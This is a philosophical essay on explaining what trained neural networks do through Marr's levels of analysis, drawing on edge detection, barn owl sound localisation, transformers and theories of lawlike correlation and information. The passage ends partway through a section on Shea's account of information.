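# Explaining what a trained neural network does by its task, the regularities it relies on and its strategy

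## The three levels of explanation and the parts of a trained network

A trained neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that no programmer chose. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the program does well on a set of examples, and often the program then does well on new cases too. Its makers can therefore end up with a program that works without being able to explain how. A task-relative explanation is one kind of explanation they could give. It states what counts as success at the system's task, which regularities in the world make success possible, and what steps the system takes to get from those regularities to correct responses. It does not cover other facts about the system, such as how much electricity it uses.

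The best-known version of the idea comes from David Marr (1982), a neuroscientist who studied vision. He held that nobody could understand what nerve cells do without also analysing the problem they solve. He thought that any machine that processes information needs explaining at three levels, which he introduced with the example of a supermarket cash register.

### The cash register

Marr's first level, the computational level, covers what a system computes and why that computation suits its task. The register adds. Why addition, and not multiplication? Marr answers with four rules that shoppers take for granted:

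- Buying nothing costs nothing, and adding nothing to a basket leaves its price unchanged.
- The order in which goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
- Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately does not affect it either.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Addition obeys all of these. Multiplication breaks the first, since a free item would wipe out the bill.

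Marr goes further and calls it a theorem that the rules define addition, which is a little too strong. A register that handles amounts from 0 to 99 pence and wraps round after 99, so that 60 and 50 make 10, also obeys all four rules. It performs modular addition, an operation on which researchers have trained some much-studied networks. Excluding it requires a further rule, for instance that a one-penny item always raises the total by a penny. If prices are in whole pence, only ordinary addition then satisfies all the rules. Adding this rule doesn't change the form of Marr's argument, in which facts about shopping, not about the machine, determine which computation is right.

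The algorithmic level describes the representations a system uses and the steps it follows. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as 100101 in binary or as XXXVII, and each notation makes some facts easy to read off and others hard. Decimal notation shows at a glance whether a number is a power of ten, binary shows whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication hard. Cash registers usually work with decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when a column comes to more than nine.

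The implementational level covers the gears or transistors that physically represent the digits and do the carrying. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the cash register using quite different materials. Marr also mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that played noughts and crosses by the standard unbeatable method.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Hardware favours some algorithms over others. Connections take few resources in a brain, for example, which suits methods that do many things at once. A good explanation of a given fact may need only one or two of the levels. Marr attributes the afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb mainly to the physical mechanism of vision. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, defend keeping all three, though philosophers disagree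 about what the "why" half of the computational level demands. Bechtel and Shagrir base their case for the algorithmic level on patterns of organisation that give the same result in different materials. For example, two components that each suppress the other can form a switch that stays on after its input has weakened, and a list of the parts would not show what all such switches have in common.

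### Tasks, regularities and strategies

A task consists of a set of inputs, a set of possible responses, and a norm that determines which responses are correct. The norm comes from outside the machine, so a cash register that adds perfectly would still fail in a business that needed its numbers multiplied.

Most interesting tasks lack the explicit rules that shopping has, and success at them depends on how the world happens to be arranged. Marr's example is work by Land and McCann on colour vision. The task is to recover a surface's reflectance, the share of light it reflects, from an image. The brightness of a patch in the image depends on both the reflectance and the amount of light falling on the surface, so one brightness value is not enough. However, lighting usually changes gradually across a scene, while reflectance often changes sharply where one surface meets another. This is a regularity,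 a pattern that holds across many cases and that a system can exploit. Filtering out the gradual changes leaves mostly the variation due to the surfaces. Marr had come to reject this as an account of colour vision by the time he wrote about the cash register, but he still valued it for showing what a correct analysis would look like.

A strategy is the way a system gets from inputs to correct responses, including the regularities it exploits and the steps it takes. It therefore spans two of Marr's levels. The regularities help explain why a computation suits its task, which is part of the computational level, and the steps belong to the algorithmic level. Knowing the strategy also makes it possible to predict where the system will fail. For example, a system that treats every sharp change as a change of surface will mistake the edge of a crisp shadow for a new surface.

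Different algorithms can carry out the same computation. To add 15 to 37, a machine could work column by column, count up fifteen times from 37, or look the pair up in a stored table. All three answer 52, so correct answers alone don't show which algorithm the machine uses. The algorithms differ in speed and in how they fail. Counting takes longer as the number being added grows, and lookup fails for any pair missing from the table.

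### What a trained network consists of

The basic part of a network is a unit. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products along with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result, h, is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

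A toy network can compute the distance between two inputs, x and y, by adding the activations of two units, max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x). The first unit covers the case where x is larger, and the second covers the case where y is larger. If the inputs are never negative, another network could compute the same distance by different steps. It would have three units, with activations max(0, x − y), x and y, and its output would be 2·max(0, x − y) − x + y. This network starts from y − x and adds 2(x − y) whenever x is larger.

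Nobody can pick weights by hand for a network with billions of them, so training does it. A loss function scores how bad the outputs are. For a model that predicts text, the loss on one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually came next: about 0.7 if p was a half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training computes how the loss L would change with each weight and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

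w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. The examples come from a training distribution, the population of cases from which the developers draw their data. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the learning environment, but do not typically decide the final values of the weights. To that extent, they do not decide how the network solves the problem.

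Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, use an architecture called the transformer. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe its workings. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block an attention layer brings information from earlier tokens into the vector at the current position, by taking a weighted average in which the weighting itself depends on the vectors. The vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward layer, built from units like those above, then processes each position separately. At the end the model computes a score z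 for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Most of the training consists of predicting the next token in vast amounts of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, give answers that human raters prefer, and work through problems at length before answering.

### The full trace of a computation

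Anyone who has the weights can inspect all of this. People still fail to predict what language models can do, even though, as Keller and Eisenmann observe, these models seem to be understood already at each of Marr's levels. Engineers know the hardware, the software specifies the matrix multiplications, and the developers wrote the loss function.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe an explanation that every network has. For a network f and an input x with f(x) = y, this explanation lists, in order, every operation the network performs on x to produce y. They call this trace the "straightforward explanation", and it amounts to a formal proof that f(x) = y.

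Given the inputs 7 and 3, the first toy network computes 7 − 3 = 4 and keeps the 4, computes 3 − 7 = −4 and replaces it with 0, then adds 4 + 0 to get 4. This trace is accurate and complete, but it covers only one input, and swapping the 7 and the 3 produces a different trace. It also doesn't mention distance or explain why distance would be the right thing to compute. With only two units, a reader fills in both without noticing. In a language model, the trace for one predicted token can include billions of multiplications, and changing a word in the prompt requires a new trace.

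Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that understanding involves compression. Someone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting position can predict its next swing without a table of measurements. The trace compresses nothing. Compression alone is not enough, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit, since a zipped file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. An explanation must be short and in a form that people can apply to new cases. Nothing guarantees that every network has such an explanation. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the hope that one always exists, and they offer no argument for it.

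Researchers can measure every activation exactly, change any of them and rerun the network as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. So there is some case for calling the trace a perfect causal explanation. But these experiments give answers one case at a time, and a strategy is supposed to cover a whole class of cases.

Researchers disagree about which level the trace belongs to. Keller and Eisenmann call the matrix multiplications the model's algorithm, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi put them at the implementational level. The second choice seems better. Two transformers of the same design run through the same sequence of operations even if one learned from chess games and the other from recipes, so the sequence cannot distinguish how each solves its task. The difference lies in their weights, which are not labeled.

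### The learning process and the trained network

Researchers have applied Marr's levels to two different things under the heading of machine learning, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, applied them mainly to methods of learning. One of their cases is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that bring the most reward. The Bellman equation expresses this goal:

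Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

In words, the value of taking action a in situation s is the expected sum of the immediate reward r and γ times the value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′, where γ is a discount factor. Q-learning belongs to the algorithmic level. It repeatedly adjusts the system's estimates so that they fit that equation more closely, though other learning rules would serve the same goal. The implementational level includes the network architecture, the optimiser and other engineering choices.

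The three levels are useful for sorting out arguments about design. Critics had complained that DQN lacks a real concept of a ball or a paddle in the game Breakout. Hamrick and Mohamed show that this complaint could be about the goal, which never mentions objects, or about the type of network, which may be poorly suited to representing them. Neither interpretation requires checking whether some pattern of activations in a trained DQN tracks the ball.

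Davies and Khakzar (2024) make this point in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. They argue that analysing the learning process does not establish what the finished network represents or which algorithm it has learned, and that applying the levels to the finished network is trivial until someone has interpreted its internal states. Until then, we can only say that its representations are its vectors and its algorithm is the whole pass from input to output, which is true of any network.

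He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give three examples of substantial claims one could make about a language model. The first is that the model can complete sentences grammatically. The second is that it does so by finding the subject, working out whether the subject is singular or plural, and matching the verb. The third is that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number. A model could complete sentences grammatically without using the method in the second claim. Testing whether it uses that method requires finding out which internal states, if any, encode grammatical number.

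Davies and Khakzar's argument is convincing for the algorithmic level but weaker for the computational level, where one can learn something without looking inside the network. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) treat Marr's shopping rules as axioms and look for similar axioms that a language model should satisfy. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to one. They report that judgements from GPT-4, a model released in 2023, systematically violated such identities. This finding doesn't show what inside the model produces the violations.

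How much of this a person needs to know depends on what they want from the system. Zednik made early use of Marr's levels to sort the questions people ask about opaque systems. His example was a program that scores loan applicants. The bank clerk who types in an applicant's details needs to know what the program does, meaning which inputs it takes and what it returns. Engineers who repair or improve it ask how it works, and sometimes where in the program a step takes place. Most of the others ask why the program does what it does. A loan officer has to know that a score of 0.794 means a high risk of default, a rejected applicant may want to know which facts about them counted, and a regulator needs to find out whether the program has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk.

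Zednik answers the "why" questions by looking outwards, at the regularity in the world that the program's behaviour tracks. Zednik is right that the answer consists of such a regularity, but finding it may still require looking inside the program. If applicants born abroad also tend to have low incomes in the bank's records, the program's scores on those records may be much the same whether it relies on birthplace or income.

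## Why a computation suits its task: edge detection and sound localisation

Facts about light and surfaces have to explain why a visual computation suits its task, as the shopping rules do for the cash register. Marr called such facts natural or physical constraints. Edge detection is one of his main examples, and philosophers often return to it when they argue about the "why" half of the computational level.

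### The edge detector

An image gives a brightness I(x, y) for every point. An edge detector should pick out the points where something in the scene has an edge, such as the rim of a cup. In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) proposed a detector that blurs the image, takes the second derivative of the blurred brightness, and marks the zero-crossings, which are the places where the second derivative changes sign.

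A row of eight pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right, is enough to show the procedure. Pixels beyond each end have the same brightness as the pixel at that end. A pixel's blurred value is half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. The second derivative at a pixel is the sum of its two neighbours' blurred values minus twice its own blurred value.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
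|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Blurred | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second derivative | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The sign in the bottom row changes between pixels 4 and 5, where the brightness jumps. The second derivative is positive before the jump, because the blurred brightness rises more and more steeply there, and negative after it, because the rise levels off.

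When brightness rises steadily, as in 10, 15, 20, 25, the second derivative is zero everywhere and never changes sign, so the detector reports no edge. The detector blurs the image because real images are noisy. Without blurring, a noisy row of 10, 12, 10, 12, 10 has second derivatives of −4, 4 and −4, and the detector would report an edge at every pixel. Blurring turns that row into a string of 11s.

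Applying the weights ¼, 0, −½, 0, ¼ to the original row combines the two operations in a single pass and gives the same bottom line. At pixel 4, for instance, ¼ × 10 − ½ × 10 + ¼ × 50 = 10.

Marr and Hildreth's detector does this in two dimensions and with smoother weights. It blurs with a Gaussian, the bell-shaped function

G(x, y) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the blur. It then applies the Laplacian, ∇², which adds the second derivative in the horizontal direction to the one in the vertical direction. Writing r for the distance from the centre, the combined filter is

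∇²G = −(1 / πσ⁴) · (1 − r² / 2σ²) · exp(−r² / 2σ²)

Like the toy weights, the filter ∇²G is negative in the middle and positive further out. The detector marks the zero-crossings of ∇²G * I. The star means convolution, which is sliding the filter across the image I and taking the weighted sum at every position.

Marr and Hildreth wanted a blur that removes detail finer than a chosen scale and averages only nearby points. These aims conflict, because a filter that covers a smaller patch of the image lets through a wider range of coarse and fine detail. They chose the Gaussian because it is the only function that gives the best possible trade-off. When they tried a filter that met only the first aim, strong edges were accompanied by extra lines that matched nothing in the scene. They chose the Laplacian to reduce computation. Ordinary second derivatives have a direction, so a detector would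 need several of them to catch edges at all orientations. The Laplacian treats every direction alike, so one filter is enough. However, it can put an edge slightly to one side of its true position where the brightness varies unevenly along the edge.

### Why zero-crossings find edges

Nothing in this arithmetic refers to objects. In his book *Vision*, Marr wrote of the zero-crossings that "we have no right to call these edges" unless we can say why the name is justified.

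His answer starts from what makes brightness change in an image. The light may change, as at the border of a shadow, the surface may turn or give way to another at a different distance, or the surface may reflect a different share of the light, as where paint begins. All of these changes happen at particular places. The visible world consists of contours, creases, scratches and shadows, and hardly ever of ripples spread over a whole scene. A physical change should therefore produce a zero-crossing at the same place in filters of several widths, while crossings that appear in only one filter may have no single cause. Marr and Hildreth therefore treated a crossing as the trace of one physical change if it had the same position and orientation in at least two filters of neighbouring sizes.

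In *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, the philosopher Aliya Rumana quotes a thought experiment from Oron Shagrir's *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2010) that shows how much edge detection depends on such facts. Shagrir imagines a world whose surfaces change reflectance sharply across their solid faces. If black and white tiles covered every object there, for example, the detector would do the same calculations as it does here but would mostly mark the borders of tiles. The detector is the same inside in both worlds, so no description of its insides can explain why it finds the boundaries of objects in one and not in the other.

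Rumana points out that some of this trouble already occurs in the real world. Glare on a smooth mug makes a patch of 50s in a row of 10s, and the detector marks both sides of the patch, though the mug has no edge there. The detector can also miss the edge of a rounded object. If a column darkens steadily towards its side and the wall behind is as dark as that side, there is no crossing where the column ends. Marr wrote that edges of critical importance for the three-dimensional scene often cannot be found from brightness changes at all.

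The detector is wrong to mark glare if its task is to find the boundaries of objects, but not if its task is to describe brightness changes that have a physical cause. Marr and Hildreth wanted the second, and they listed changes in illumination among the causes. Rumana calls the correlation between zero-crossings and physical edges weak, but doesn't give a measurement. Even an imperfect correlation can explain why a detector does much better than chance, and the exceptions to it explain the detector's errors.

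### A shared structure, or a formula with a gloss

The tiled world shows that a mechanism's surroundings matter, but not what relation between the two makes the mechanism suitable. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, propose that the relation is a shared mathematical description. The edge detector computes zero-crossings of a second derivative. The light reflected from a scene changes sharply at the boundaries of objects, so the second derivative of its intensity crosses zero there.

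Bechtel and Shagrir give a neater example, a circuit in the brain stem that controls where the eyes point. The circuit receives signals for how fast an eye is turning and has to produce signals for its position. A change of position is the integral of speed over time, so an eye that turns at 100 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second moves by 5 degrees. The circuit integrates its input, so its input and output signals are related in the same way as the speeds and positions they represent. A circuit that factorised its input instead would send the eyes to the wrong place.

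Their other main example is stereo vision, where facts about the world narrow down the computation in almost the same way as the shopping rules do. To judge depth from two eyes, the brain must match each feature in the left image with the feature in the right image that came from the same object. With four dots in each image, there are sixteen possible pairs, of which only four are correct. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio imposed two conditions. Each dot may match at most one dot in the other image, and the disparity, which is the shift in a feature's position between the two images, must vary smoothly almost everywhere.

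A matching that meets these conditions tends to be right because of facts about the physical world, not anything in the images themselves. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and matter holds together in objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. If most surfaces were spiky, disparity would jump at almost every point, and the same computation would not produce correct matches.

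In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Frances Egan treats the mathematical function that the edge detector computes, the Laplacian of a Gaussian, as the central description of the device. Egan calls this description function-theoretic. It would still be true if the device were in an ear or in a brain kept alive in a vat. It is useful because mathematicians already understand such functions and know many ways to compute them. Egan also describes a theory of reaching in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. A sailor who knows where the ship and a buried treasure lie relative to the home port can use the same subtraction to plot a course to the treasure.

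Words like "edge" then belong to what Egan calls a gloss, which explains to interested readers how the mathematics helps with seeing. Egan illustrates this with a device called Visua, whose states track the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical device tracks shadows, and this helps its owner to see. A textbook for both planets would need a new word covering edges and shadows (Egan suggests "edgedow"), but the mathematics would be the same. The gloss also explains how the device can be wrong. If it marks a shadow on Earth as an edge, it has calculated correctly and is wrong only relative to the task of finding edges.

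Shagrir and Bechtel complain that Egan neglects the environment, without which the formula cannot explain why edge detection succeeds. The complaint has little force against *How to Think about Mental Content*, which includes in the theory proper the fact that sharp brightness changes that coincide at several scales usually correspond to boundaries or to changes in reflectance or lighting. Shagrir and Bechtel allow that talk of what cells represent may be only a gloss. Both sides accept that an explanation needs the formula together with facts about the world, but they differ over how the two connect. Egan asks only that computing the function in the normal environment be enough for the ability, whereas Shagrir and Bechtel also require the function to mirror something in the environment.

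### Three objections to the identity account

Rumana calls the relation that makes a mechanism appropriate to a task "mechanism-task fit". Shagrir and Bechtel describe this relation in several ways, some of them quite loose. The strictest is that a mechanism fits a task because the same mathematical description is true of both. Rumana calls this the computational identity account and makes three objections to it.

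One criticism of Shagrir and Bechtel's view is that it confuses a problem with its solution. Finding zero-crossings of ∇²G * I is one way of detecting edges. Machine vision now mostly uses other methods, such as one that John Canny published in 1986, which solve the same problem. A description of the task should let us recognise all of these methods as attempts at it, and the formula does not. The criticism is fair for some of what Shagrir and Bechtel write, but it does not apply to their treatment of stereo vision. There the task is to pair up features that come from the same object, and the two conditions on matching describe what the brain computes to do this. Rumana accepts that they could restate their view as an identity between the mechanism and a solution.

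This raises another objection. A task has many solutions, each best for a system with particular limits, so it is unclear which one the mechanism has to match. A system with unlimited resources, for example, would have no reason to economise. As evidence, Rumana says that Marr chose both the Gaussian and the Laplacian for efficiency. The objection still stands, but the 1980 paper supports this claim only for the Laplacian. It justifies the Gaussian by how well that function confines a blur in both space and scale, and partly by the fact that brightness changes have local causes.

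Shagrir and Bechtel argue that a rule of thumb works as well as it does because it captures a real relation between a cue and an outcome. This explains why Marr and Hildreth's detector works at all, but not why a visual system should use it rather than a more accurate one. Any answer to that question will have to mention limits on the system.

Rumana's remaining objection is that a mechanism may have no mathematical description that isn't arbitrary. Rumana doubts even the retina example, because Marr partly worked out what its cells do from the formula he wanted them to compute. But Marr also compared the formula's predictions with published recordings of cells responding to an edge, a thin bar and a wide bar, and found good qualitative agreement. The recordings support his claim about what the cells compute, but they provide little support for the wiring he proposed, for which he had no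 direct evidence.

All three objections stem from a worry about the example. Scientists inferred the retina's task partly from the behaviour of its cells, and Marr then inferred the cells' wiring partly from the task. When two descriptions depend on each other in this way, they will seem to fit together more simply than they do. Zednik's *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* describes the same problem elsewhere in the study of the mind. Researchers who model behaviour as an optimal solution to a problem often find that people depart from the optimum, and then adjust their description of the problem until the optimum matches what people do. Some critics dismiss this as fitting a model after the fact, while others defend it as an efficient way to find out what problem people are solving.

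### The barn owl and the two microphones

Rumana therefore turns to an animal whose task and mechanism scientists have described separately. In experiments from the late 1970s, a barn owl sat on a perch in complete darkness. A speaker straight ahead played a sound, and the owl turned to face it. A second speaker then played from somewhere to the left or right. The owl's response was correct if its first head turn brought its gaze onto the second speaker, within a small margin. The experimenters set this norm without relying on facts about the owl's brain. Owls do very well, usually ending within one or two degrees of the source.

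They can do it because sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first. Rumana gives a formula that relates the delay between the ears, in microseconds, to the direction of the sound, in degrees:

direction = 0.38 × delay − 0.54

A delay of 50 microseconds would mean a sound about 18.5 degrees to one side.

By the 1990s, neuroscientists had traced the mechanism of sound localisation from the ears to the turning of the head. Rumana counts ten working parts in it, each triggering the next, and asks why there are ten.

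For comparison, Rumana designs a machine that locates sounds. An insulating block separates two microphones. Whichever microphone hears the sound first starts a motor that turns the block towards that side. When the sound reaches the other microphone, a switch cuts the power and the block stops. If the motor runs at the right speed, the block ends up facing the source, because a longer delay gives it longer to turn. The machine is only a thought experiment. If it were the size of an owl's head, Rumana's formula implies that the motor would have to make more than a thousand revolutions a second and then stop instantly.

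The machine is meant to reveal the task's generic constraints, the conditions anything must meet to do the task at a given success rate. Information about direction arrives spread across the whole machine, as a difference between its two sides, and leaves as a movement of the whole machine. In between, particular parts have to carry it. Rumana suggests that anything that does the task competently must encode the direction in at least two of its parts. The machine shows that two kinds of part are enough, but a working example cannot rule out a cleverer design that manages with fewer. Rumana concedes this and offers the machine as evidence, which later findings could overturn.

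Whether a generic constraint applies also depends on how much the task varies. Rumana's other example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Rumana holds that nobody can reliably answer it without following the rules of algebra in some form, but this is true only if the prices vary. If they are fixed, somebody can simply memorise the answer, "five cents".

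The owl needs more parts than the machine because its brain must also weigh a sound against everything else that calls for movement and decide which gets control of the muscles. Rumana proposes that the brain must represent each of these demands in a small cluster of neurons on one side to keep them from interfering with one another. The sound's direction is at first a difference in timing between the left and right halves of the auditory system, so neither half contains it alone. One early stage converts this difference into the position of a few active neurons on a single side. Rumana adds that information can move only a short way at a time between widespread codes, such as the timing difference, and very local ones. The owl therefore needs six parts to narrow the information down and four to spread it out again into a turn of the head.

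These constraints are performer-specific because they apply to the owl and not to the machine. Rumana presents them as informed speculation and admits that they raise a difficulty. An explanation of this kind has to hold some features of the owl fixed and let others vary. Holding the whole brain fixed explains nothing, because then the owl uses ten parts only because it has ten parts. But if too much varies, nothing is left to distinguish the owl from the machine. Rumana has no general rule for deciding which features to hold fixed.

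The identity account explains at least one thing about the owl better than Rumana allows. The formula for direction describes both how delays depend on the positions of sounds and, to within a degree or two, how far the owl turns its head for a given delay. This shared description explains why turning by that amount brings the owl to face the speaker. It doesn't explain why the mechanism has ten parts. Constraints do seem more likely to explain that, so the two accounts partly answer different questions.

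### How success is possible and how it comes about

Rumana proposes that a mechanism fits a task when its features satisfy the generic and the performer-specific constraints on doing the task at a given rate of success. What Rumana calls a task-fitting explanation cites those features to show how success is possible for that performer. A mechanistic explanation describes what the parts do, and so shows how success actually comes about. For the owl, a task-fitting explanation cites the chain of ten parts that lets information about a sound get through the crowded region where the brain selects movements, while a mechanistic explanation describes the firing of the particular neurons that turn the head on a particular night.

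Philosophers often use "how-possibly explanation" for a guess at a mechanism that could produce some result, such as Marr's hypothetical wiring for the retina. Rumana uses the term for task-fitting explanations, which take the real mechanism and explain why success is possible with it.

The proposal needs more facts about the outside world than Rumana's list of constraints on the owl includes. If a wall blocked the direct sound and only an echo reached the owl, it would turn towards the echo, even though all ten parts worked as before and it still satisfied every constraint on its anatomy. The owl's usual success depends on a stable relation between the delay and the direction of the source. Rumana puts that relation into the description of the task, but the explanation still depends on it, and it is the same kind of fact that the edge detector lacks in Shagrir's tiled world. Constraints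 on a mechanism therefore add to an explanation based on regularities in the world but cannot replace it.

Zednik would count all of this as mechanistic explanation. On this reading of Marr, researchers study a mechanism's surroundings to learn which complications it has to cope with and which regularities it might exploit, so that they can describe the mechanism correctly. That is good advice for discovering mechanisms. But the owl behind the wall has the same mechanism as the owl in the open, so the difference in their success must come from their surroundings, whether or not the full explanation is called mechanistic.

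### From retinas and owls to trained networks

A trained network meets Rumana's demand for separate descriptions more easily than either animal. The developers of an image classifier write down the images, the possible labels and the rule for scoring answers before training begins. Afterwards they have a complete record of the weights. Nobody has to infer the scoring rule from the weights or the weights from the scoring rule. Training does make the weights depend on the rule, but this is dependence of cause and effect, and Rumana's worry was about scientists' inferences. (Whether the training objective is also the task that the finished network performs is a further question.)

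The edge detector itself carries over almost unchanged. Marr suggested that one type of cell in the visual system carries the positive values of the filtered image and another type the negative values, so that a zero-crossing lies between two neighbouring cells of opposite types when both are active. The units of a network can do the same. Let s₄ and s₅ be the filtered values at pixels 4 and 5 of the toy row, and take two units with activations

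h₁ = max(0, s₄) and h₂ = max(0, −s₅)

Both activations equal 10, which signals an edge between the two pixels. A researcher can read from the weights exactly what these units compute, but not whether the images will come from a world of plain mugs or tiled ones. For a retina, the tiled world can only be a thought experiment, but a researcher can test a network on pictures of tiled objects without changing its weights and count the errors.

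A trained network always has an exact mathematical description, its trace, so Rumana's complaint that such descriptions are missing does not apply to networks in its original form. The difficulty is finding a description that also applies to something in the world, as integration describes both the brain-stem circuit and the moving eye.

Separating task from mechanism is also less reliable for parts of a network than for the whole. Suppose a researcher notices that a unit deep inside a classifier is active for pictures with curved outlines, and calls it a curve detector. No developer gave the unit that task. The researcher inferred it from the activations and may then be impressed by how well the unit's weights suit it. The retina came to look like such a good fit in the same way. It is safer to state how the unit should respond to new pictures before testing it on them.

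Constraints can be firmer for networks than for owls, because some of them follow from the network's design. For example, a transformer might have to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". The generic constraint is that any system that gets varied sentences of this kind right must let whether the subject is singular or plural affect its choice of verb. The transformer's design adds a second constraint, because information about "keys" can reach the position of "cabinet" only through an attention layer. A system that took in the whole sentence at once would not need that step.

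We can know both constraints and still not know the transformer's strategy. It might find the grammatical subject, or it might copy the number of the first noun. Both methods satisfy the constraints here and give "are". They give different answers for a sentence that begins "Near the cabinets the key", where the first noun is plural and the subject is singular.

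## Lawlike correlations and how they explain success

A transformer that chooses between "is" and "are" by copying the number of the first noun will often be right, because the first noun in an English sentence is often the subject. Its success depends on a correlation between a noun's position and its grammatical role. Marr and Hildreth's detector similarly depends on a correlation between zero-crossings and physical edges. Correlations are easy to find, but only some can explain why a system succeeds on cases that nobody has collected yet.

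### Law and coincidence

Suppose a programmer has ten photographs, each labelled "cat" or "dog", and measures 1,024 irrelevant features of each one. Each feature is present or absent at random, with equal probability. The chance that a given feature matches the labels on all ten photographs is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so on average one feature will match all ten. That feature has a 50% chance of matching the label on an eleventh photograph.

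A correlation is nomic, or lawlike, if it holds because of a law or some other stable cause. Such a correlation supports conclusions about what would have happened in other circumstances. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) gives the example of a thermometer that reads 72°F in a room at that temperature, while a room in another house happens to be at 72°F too. The thermometer carries information only about its own room, because the reading would have been different if that room had been colder, whereas the other room's temperature would have made no difference.

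Two things can be correlated without either causing the other. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm but does not cause it. Both depend on the state of the atmosphere.

A stable cause may also operate only within limits. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, imagines a shade of green that, on meat, is a sign of a harmful bacterium. Someone who falls ill after eating such meat starts to avoid all food of that colour, including some vegetables. In leaves, the same shade is a sign of a poison that plants make to deter animals, so the person is right to avoid the vegetables, but only by luck, since the bacterium has nothing to do with the leaves. Shea therefore requires a correlation to hold for a single reason across the whole region in which a system relies on it. A person who has learned from a few young trees that each ring stands for a year can correctly date a tree with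 forty-two rings, because rings match years for the same reason in older trees.

Testing a network on fresh examples from its training distribution will expose coincidences like the one in the ten photographs, but it won't show how widely the reason behind a real correlation applies.

### A probability of one

Dretske wanted a definition of information that did not depend on anyone's interpretation. In his theory, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

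P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. The signal must make it certain that s is F, and the receiver must not have been certain beforehand. These probabilities have to reflect a lawful dependence, so a perfect match in the records is not enough. If one person happens to ring a friend whenever a stranger rings somebody else, neither telephone call carries information about the other.

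Dretske required certainty rather than a high probability such as 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal that gave a probability of 0.91 that an animal was brown and 0.91 that it was a horse could carry the information that it was brown and the information that it was a horse, but not that it was a brown horse. (If the two were independent, the probability of a brown horse would be about 0.83.) Information could also be lost along a chain of signals, even if each one met the threshold. Dretske also thought that information should be enough for knowledge, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

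Under this strict definition, a signal can never carry false information. Rupert, in *Representation and Mental Representation*, gives the example of an internal state that normally occurs when a cow is present but sometimes occurs when the animal is a horse. Because the state does not make it certain that there is a cow, it carries only the information that there is a cow or a horse. That information is true every time, so the definition does not count the state as mistaken when the animal is a horse. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, thought that requiring certainty was an error, but one that did not undermine the general plan.

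Dretske accepted that false information isn't information, just as a decoy duck isn't a duck, and he appealed to learning to explain error. A child taught to recognise birds develops an internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If an aeroplane later triggers that state, the child has represented the aeroplane as a bird. As Rupert explains, Dretske later tied what a state represents to reward. Suppose an internal state leads someone to fetch a milking stool, and this is rewarded because a cow is there. The state then acquires the function of indicating cows, even though a horse can still trigger it.

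Dretske also treated certain background conditions as fixed. A voltmeter carries information about voltage even though its spring might break one day, because the probabilities assume a working spring. This accounts for rare breakdowns, but not for the errors of an image classifier that mislabels one picture in seven while working normally. By Dretske's definition, the classifier's answers carry no information about the correct labels, even though they are far more accurate than guesses.

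His argument for certainty is much stronger when applied to knowledge than to success. A gambler who bets on red at every draw from the bag with 94 red balls never knows what colour the next ball will be, but the contents of the bag still explain why the gambler wins about 94 bets in 100.

### A machine that finds its charger

Shea's definition asks for much less. One thing carries correlational information about another if it changes the other's probability at all:

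P(G | F) ≠ P(G)

F is a state of the first thing and G is a state of the second. The information is exploitable if, for a single reason, F raises the probability of G throughout some region or lowers it throughout that region. The correlation needs to be stronger in some cases than in others. Even a very weak sign of a predator may be worth heeding, because missing a predator is so dangerous.

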